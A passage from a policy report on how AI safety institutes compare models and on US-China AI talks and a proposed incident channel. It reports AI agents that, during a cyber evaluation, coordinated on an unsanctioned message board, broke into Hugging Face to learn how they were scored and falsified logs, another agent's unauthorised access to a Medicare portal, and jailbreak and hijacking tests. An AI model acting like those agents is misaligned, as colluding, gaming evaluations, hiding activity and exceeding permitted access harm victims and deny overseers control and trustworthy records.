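| UK AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

All four answers could be right. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro scored about as well as Opus 4.6 on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It fell well behind on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), a private software test (44% against 60%) and hacking challenges (32% against 46%). DeepSeek left those three tests out of its selection, while CAISI gave them a lot of weight. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which helps guard against picking flattering ones, though someone still had to decide which to include.

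CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, and converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap in months comes from finding when the leading American models had a score like V4 Pro's.

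The choice of measure also affects the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted the widening gap in CAISI's chart with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, which showed the gap holding fairly steady. The article added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". That may be so, but the scores aren't evidence of it. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that a partisan tester might have left out. Seven months earlier, it had found DeepSeek more expensive.

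### The same result, judged differently

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and both institutes tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed its cyber abilities near those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. On the institute's simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, but UK AISI gave this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

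The institutes drew different lessons from these similar measurements. CAISI focused mainly on who was ahead, and stressed that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI was more concerned with how soon criminals would catch up. It stressed that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, and concluded that defenders had only a short time to prepare before today's leading abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

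A lag of a few months can also look small even when the gap in ability is large. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded. So GLM-5.2 could be four months behind and still score only 21% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Barry found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

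CAISI's 2026 tests also undercut Lutnick's claim about foreign AI. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, and the model seemed fairly resistant to public jailbreaks. But it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

Some American lawmakers doubt that such tests can settle the matter. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks before the federal government paid to remove it. The report found that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, but no test result could disprove such a claim, so an official who accepts it is judging the supplier, not the model. Tests also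 couldn't have disproved the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude.

### How test design changes the score

Two institutes with no political stake could still get different scores from the same model, because a benchmark leaves many choices to the tester.

The wording of the prompt matters even in mathematics. CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without it. The tools and the budget matter more for agents, which work through a task in many steps. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a short cyber task. CAISI allowed one million on its hacking challenges, but it counts most of the tokens a model reads at a small fraction of the rate for tokens it writes, so the two budgets are in different units.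 When UK AISI checked whether its budget affected the comparison, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens.

The number of attempts a model gets, and how testers score them, can greatly change the reported result. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of its tries. A tester who gives it five tries and reports the average will report about 30%. A tester who counts the task as solved if any of the five tries works will usually report a success, because the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The second measure is closer to the position of a criminal, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and reported the average.

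Testers also have to decide which version of a model to examine. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for its capability tests, to measure the models' full capabilities, and left the filters on for its safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of through Z.ai's service, and warns that tests through the service might give different results. UK AISI found that V4 Pro sometimes refused a cyber task, and got round this by asking again.

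Grading may be the least visible choice. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test, even after a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attack code with no malicious purpose stated. Testers who used only one of these sets would rate its safeguards as either fairly good or nonexistent, depending on the set. The jailbreaks also often made the model's answers less detailed, so graders could disagree about whether a jailbreak had worked if one counted any compliance as success and another required useful detail.

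Language also matters, because a filter trained mostly on English may miss a request in another language that it would catch in English, and so may the software that grades the answer.

### Three successes in ten

Two institutes can also get different results by chance alone. If a model succeeds at a task in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, but its true rate over thousands of runs could be quite different.

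If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. For three successes in ten, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which three or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time. That is about 7%. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that succeeds two times in three.

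If a second institute runs the same test and sees six successes, its interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the first. If the true rate were 45%, two institutes with ten runs each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Newspapers might report that one institute found the model twice as capable as the other did, even though both ran the same test. The overlap doesn't prove that the institutes agree, because ten runs each are too few to tell.

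More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. Thirty successes in 100 runs still give an interval of 21% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, each institute would need about 40 runs. By UK AISI's figures, one run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400 at list prices, which an institute could afford.

The calculation also helps interpret a real joint test. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. They tested the model on UK AISI's network "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed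 models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

Those counts alone are weak evidence of a difference, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and six in ten with one as low as 26%. But the testers also found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. That result rules out a true success rate much above 9% for Kimi K3. The institutes therefore had good reason to call it significantly weaker than the frontier.

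They also cautioned that one success shows only that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker.

Running a test more times doesn't remove differences caused by its design. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of 0.9 points. In the joint assessment two weeks later, the same model scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the change. It doesn't affect any conclusion, since Kimi K3 scored 32%. But it looks a little large for chance, and CAISI took part in both tests.

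### The network's joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, set out to find the causes of such differences. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tasks covered general academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the tests on two platforms, Inspect, which UK AISI built, and Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit unrelated to Moonshot AI. Members recorded how they ran each test, debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They published lessons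 for future tests and played down the model's scores, which was sensible for a first attempt but meant that the public learned little about Llama.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both AI and human graders marked the answers.

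The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders both varied with the language and the type of harm, which makes a low score hard to interpret. If a model seems less safe in Telugu, its safeguards may be weaker there, but the translator may also have softened the request, or the grader may have misread the reply. Having people check a sample helps separate these explanations. The participants concluded that they also needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human graders.

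In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led a strand on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader too. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members used public benchmarks on both open and closed models, and again concentrated on how to run the tests. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because small differences accumulate. An agent that misreads a tool's output early in a task may never reach the part the test was meant to measure.

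The United States was not among the participants in either of the 2025 exercises, though it remained a member.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, with CAISI as host. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the UK became the coordinator.

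The members explained the change in terms of trust. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they say that countries need shared ways to understand AI systems, so the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. Politics probably played a part too, though they don't mention it. A network with "safety" in its name would have been awkward for Britain and the United States, since Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the Trump administration had turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI that June.

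The new name leaves out the question of which models are safe enough. Members no longer have to agree on which harms count or how much risk is tolerable. They can agree on how to run a test and let each government judge the score, much as Sunstein's lawyers agree on a result without agreeing on principle. At the San Diego meeting, members reached what CAISI (2026) called a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, which reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft best practices. CAISI also said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Later in 2026 the members published a joint best-practice document, which UK AISI (2026) introduced.

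Renaming the network to reflect a narrower focus on method may well have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The United States sat out two joint exercises under the old name, then hosted the meeting that confirmed the new one, and still appears among the ten members. However, nobody has said publicly that it would otherwise have left, and the other nine members completed both exercises without it. The members also gave up less than the new name might suggest, because the joint exercises had been mostly about method since the first pilot.

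The network's purpose is also in question, because a body that works on testing methods can publish good advice for years without warning anyone that a particular model is dangerous. The clearest joint warning of 2026, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, came from the American and British institutes acting outside the network's exercises. The two had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. Their partnership has continued through a change of president and a change of name, and they published conclusions about individual models at least until the summer.

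CAISI has since become the weak point. By October the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its model assessments and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

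The centre has continued its work on testing methods. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked on 24 November for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Officials in Washington thus seem comfortable publishing test methods but much less comfortable publishing results. If that continues, the network's other members will be able to copy American methods but not check their results against American ones.

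China does not belong to the network, and no Chinese institute took part in the joint test of Kimi K3. Some Chinese researchers want comparable testing too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries. The first of its five proposals is that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. The review examined 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical testing, so many governments would have to rely on other countries' results.

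## The United States and China: from Geneva to Shenzhen

China does not belong to the network of testing institutes, so American and Chinese officials discuss AI risks mainly in direct talks. These began under President Joe Biden, lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and resumed in 2026, when Trump met President Xi Jinping three times in just over six months. By late November the two governments had promised each other a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but neither had publicly explained how the channel would work.

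### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and the leaders authorised their officials to start talks. The two governments already had different worries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials were thinking about how AI would spread through their economy, and that American talk of extreme risks, such as people losing control of an advanced system, seemed to them a bit abstract and largely unrelated.

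The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the American concern about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls on advanced chips. Sullivan said that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to, because the US was asking China to be careful with advanced AI while denying it the best hardware for developing the technology. This account comes largely from the American side, since the two former officials the newspaper quotes by name, Sullivan and Daniel Remler, both worked for Biden.

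The choice of delegates may have mattered as much as the mistrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that a technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's technology agencies had only supporting roles, and that Beijing seemed to treat the talks much like earlier climate talks, as one part of the overall relationship. A diplomat responsible for that whole relationship would naturally raise chips, a large grievance. In the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute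 the stalled meeting to this mismatch between political and technical counterparts.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, judged the results of this period "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The one concrete result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders affirmed. A country could use AI to detect missiles, rank the warnings and suggest targets, and still leave the decision to a person. Neither leader gave up much, since presumably neither wanted AI to make that decision.

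Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found the team not particularly interested. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

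### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The Trump administration's attitude changed shortly before the president's state visit to Beijing in May. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel because they were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, which both saw as a powerful hacking tool. A senior American official said only that the form of such a channel was "yet to be determined". Observers also looked for signals about chip export controls when Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Trump's plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai.

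Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, and said the two countries should promote its development as well as improve its governance, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* describes the agreement as one to "start talking" about best practices and guardrails, without the stress on development.

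By September the American agenda had narrowed to cyberattacks, which The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* connected to the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* carried both a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead preparatory AI talks in mid-September and a White House official's denial that any such meeting was planned. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' trade negotiators had covered AI in their latest round. The dialogue had apparently taken place within a trade negotiation, so the White House official may have been technically right.

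Until recently, leading voices in each country had described worry about AI as a trick by the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. The leaders still disagreed widely at the White House on 24 September, where Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and together guard against misuse of AI.

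The two governments agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase both used, and a communication channel for incidents. Their announcements are similar enough to suggest a negotiated text, but they differ in places. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese side wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

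Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, set limits on what the United States had accepted, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

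Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and talked for about an hour. The two governments gave different accounts of what they said about AI. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, relayed Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for the countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That account did not mention chips. The next day, Bessent, giving the American account, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

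| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Officials wanted to open a conversation about an emergency channel | The leaders agreed on a dialogue between the two governments about AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
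| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

The two Shenzhen accounts are compatible, since military decisions are among those a government might want to keep under human control. But only the American account describes a specific commitment. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), noted that none of the written statements after the talks included it. If the commitment is real, it goes well beyond Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

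Trump's position was unclear. According to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times article, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and later announced some "joint guardrails". At the APEC summit, he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are consistent if he meant that he would accept rules agreed with Xi but not rules written by an international body. The news accounts describe a conversation between the leaders and do not mention a separate November session of the new dialogue.

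### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

On 22 September, two days before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump announced that his administration would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House then said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

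China's foreign ministry answered that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. It did not say it would adopt the term, and every Chinese text still used "AI". According to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump's ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of Xi's reaction. Trump could therefore claim agreement without China changing its wording. The delegates at Bandung had at least agreed on one ambiguous phrase, but here each government kept its own term and accepted that the other would do the same.

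The difference could matter once the channel is in use. Among researchers, "superintelligence" usually means a future system far more capable than any human. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it this way in an essay that VOA quoted. By that definition, no "SI incident" has ever happened, because no such system exists. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, so a faulty chatbot would count as an SI incident. The officials who run the channel will presumably ignore the name and argue about specific events, but they will need a written definition, and the two governments have not published one.

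### Why the talks went further than in Geneva

Chips dominated the talks in Geneva, but China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, held three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, did not mention them. One explanation is that the two governments had set the chip dispute aside, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July when they proposed keeping export controls entirely out of the AI talks. China's ministries objected to the November rules, but China did not make its cooperation on AI depend on them.

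The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears, because chips may have come up in the meeting without being mentioned in the published accounts. Xinhua reported that Xi asked the two sides to address each other's concerns about trade, which could easily include chips. Global Times also printed a Chinese scholar's call for Washington to deal with the friction its new rules had caused. Chips were therefore still an issue, although China may have moved them into the trade talks, where Bessent also represented the United States. Nor does the explanation account for the timing. Either government could have separated the subjects in 2024, and the leaders reached an agreement in Lima while the chip controls were in force.

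The other explanation is that both governments had grown more afraid of AI after Mythos. The timing fits, because the Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue for over a year and reopened it within weeks of the model's debut. Sullivan also favored this explanation. The evidence about China is more ambiguous. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but he was describing people who feared they would never catch up with American companies. Such people might want talks to slow those companies down, however dangerous they thought AI was.

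The two countries also partly feared each other. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Yet OpenAI's agents carried out the two best-known break-ins of the summer.

The agreement seems to have come less from fear than from two leaders wanting a calm relationship and needing something to announce. If fear had been the main reason, the two sides would probably have settled first what counts as an incident and whom to call, but two months after the Washington summit they had announced neither. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* said that the promise to keep talking was perhaps the summit's biggest result for either side. Mythos probably explains why the talks restarted when they did, and keeping chips separate from the talks may have stopped them from failing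 as they did in Geneva. Neither explains why the two sides have specified so little.

### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government tell another that an AI system has done something dangerous, before the other draws its own conclusions. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and got into an American hospital's computers, the hospital's security staff would see a skilled intruder working from Chinese addresses, and the US government would have to decide whether China had attacked. A text from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

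The Chinese government can warn Washington only if it knows about the escape. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies have good reasons to delay reporting, including fear of embarrassment and lawsuits and the hope of fixing the problem quietly, so a voluntary system would tend to miss the worst cases.

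The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A low threshold fills the channel with trivial reports, each an admission that one side's companies have lost control of something. A high threshold leaves out incidents that look minor to the sender but alarming to the victim. As of 17 November, public statements had not specified a threshold, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

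Each side needs people who can understand the alerts it receives. Triolo expected each to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institute or a new regulator, who would handle most alerts themselves. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

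The hardest part may be deciding how much to disclose. The hospital needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses it used, and whether its operators have shut it down, but not what the company was testing or what else the model can do. The software flaw the agent used is harder to decide on. The hospital can't fix the flaw without knowing about it, but anyone who learns about it can use it against others, including the sender's own hospitals. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

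### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and outside investigators published fuller reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack during a cyber evaluation. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that they had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

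In the other incident, which happened earlier but became public later, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ChinaTechNews dated the access to June, and the news was public by 26 September. The article does not give the date when OpenAI or the Australian government noticed the intrusion, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

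Whether the channel would have carried an alert depends on what triggers one. The table applies four possible triggers, three based on what experts told VOA and one on Bessent's description.

| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No, because the portal is in Australia |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down (Kyle Chan, Brookings) | Doubtful | Doubtful |
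| Accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research (Sisson) | Yes | Only if the agent was part of a research project |
| A serious incident involving one side's own models (Bessent) | Yes, if officials thought it serious | Yes, if officials thought it serious |

Bessent's version is the broadest, because it depends on who built the model, regardless of whom it harmed. It also leaves the most to the sender's judgment. A US official could have decided that either case had nothing to do with China and sent nothing. That would be defensible for the Medicare portal, but less so for Hugging Face, where Chinese developers also publish their models.

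Even with a trigger that covered Hugging Face, the alert would have been late. The American government could not have warned anyone that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI worked it out, seven days after the attack ended. For four of those days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have spent those four days looking at hundreds of coordinated attackers with falsified logs. The published descriptions of the channel mention only alerts, and a channel that carried only alerts from the responsible side would be useless in that period. The victim's government would also need a way to ask whether the other side's companies recognised the attack, and the other government would need to be able to put the question to all its laboratories within hours.

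The Medicare case shows the limits of a two-country arrangement. Australia had the most interest in an early warning but is not a party to the arrangement. An American ally can presumably learn of such incidents through other contacts, but a country with weaker ties to Washington might have to wait for press reports.

### What rivals can safely share

The most modest proposal, from MacCarthy and Schonander, requires no agreement. Each side would describe its technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and adopt whatever it finds useful from the other. Neither side would make concessions, so neither would have to worry about a trap. To avoid a repeat of Geneva, each delegation would pair senior officials with technical experts. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Excluding open-source policy is a drawback,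 because the American and British institutes warned in July about weak safeguards in open-weight Chinese models.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more permanent dialogue. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A standing dialogue can therefore still stop during a crisis, when an incident channel would be most useful.

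A shared vocabulary would help with the question both governments left open in September. Sun proposes risk tiers and assessment frameworks that many countries could accept, which would give the two governments a way to describe how serious an incident is. The vocabulary could cover only incidents at first. Officials who cannot agree on how dangerous advanced AI will become might still agree that an agent that breaks into a power grid belongs in a higher tier than one that defaces a website.

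The same caution applies to joint research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether cooperation in a given field could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that research on verifying claims about AI systems, and on shared protocols, may be suitable. An agreed form for reporting incidents would pose little risk on all three counts, because it contains no information about any particular model. Joint work on hacking evaluations would be much riskier, since a good test of whether a model can attack a network can also be used to train it to do so. This makes it harder to exchange testing practices, as Bessent hopes to do. The two sides could safely compare how many attempts they allow and how they score them, which explains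 many differences between institutes, but they would probably keep their cyber tasks to themselves.

### The problem of verification

Many American policy experts doubt the value of these efforts. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers, because they saw a race that one country would win outright. The Los Angeles Times suggested that Beijing might present itself as the weaker party to win concessions. It cited as precedents China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler, who took part in Geneva, urged the Trump administration to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations".

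The strongest objection is that neither side can check whether the other complies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. An officer who has ten seconds to approve fifty targets could count as involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

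Inspectors and satellites can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Both countries also have reasons to cheat. Liao said that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and the US defence secretary announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, two months before the Shenzhen understanding. The understanding will probably do very little to limit what either military builds.

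The objection is weaker against the incident channel. A government that receives an alert can verify the most useful part by checking its own computers for the intrusion, though it can't verify the explanation. A state could attack deliberately, then call to say that an experiment had gone wrong. That excuse would work once or twice at most, and even a doubtful call gives the victim a reason to wait before retaliating. An exchange of technical practices needs even less verification, because neither side promises anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, but he still saw dialogue as a useful way to build confidence.

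The arrangement has survived the small shock of the November chip rules, but it has not yet faced a change of president or a serious incident between the two countries. Much of it seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any further step is more likely to come from the leaders' own meeting than from the summit. The trade truce that has kept the relationship calm expires on 10 January 2027.

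## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

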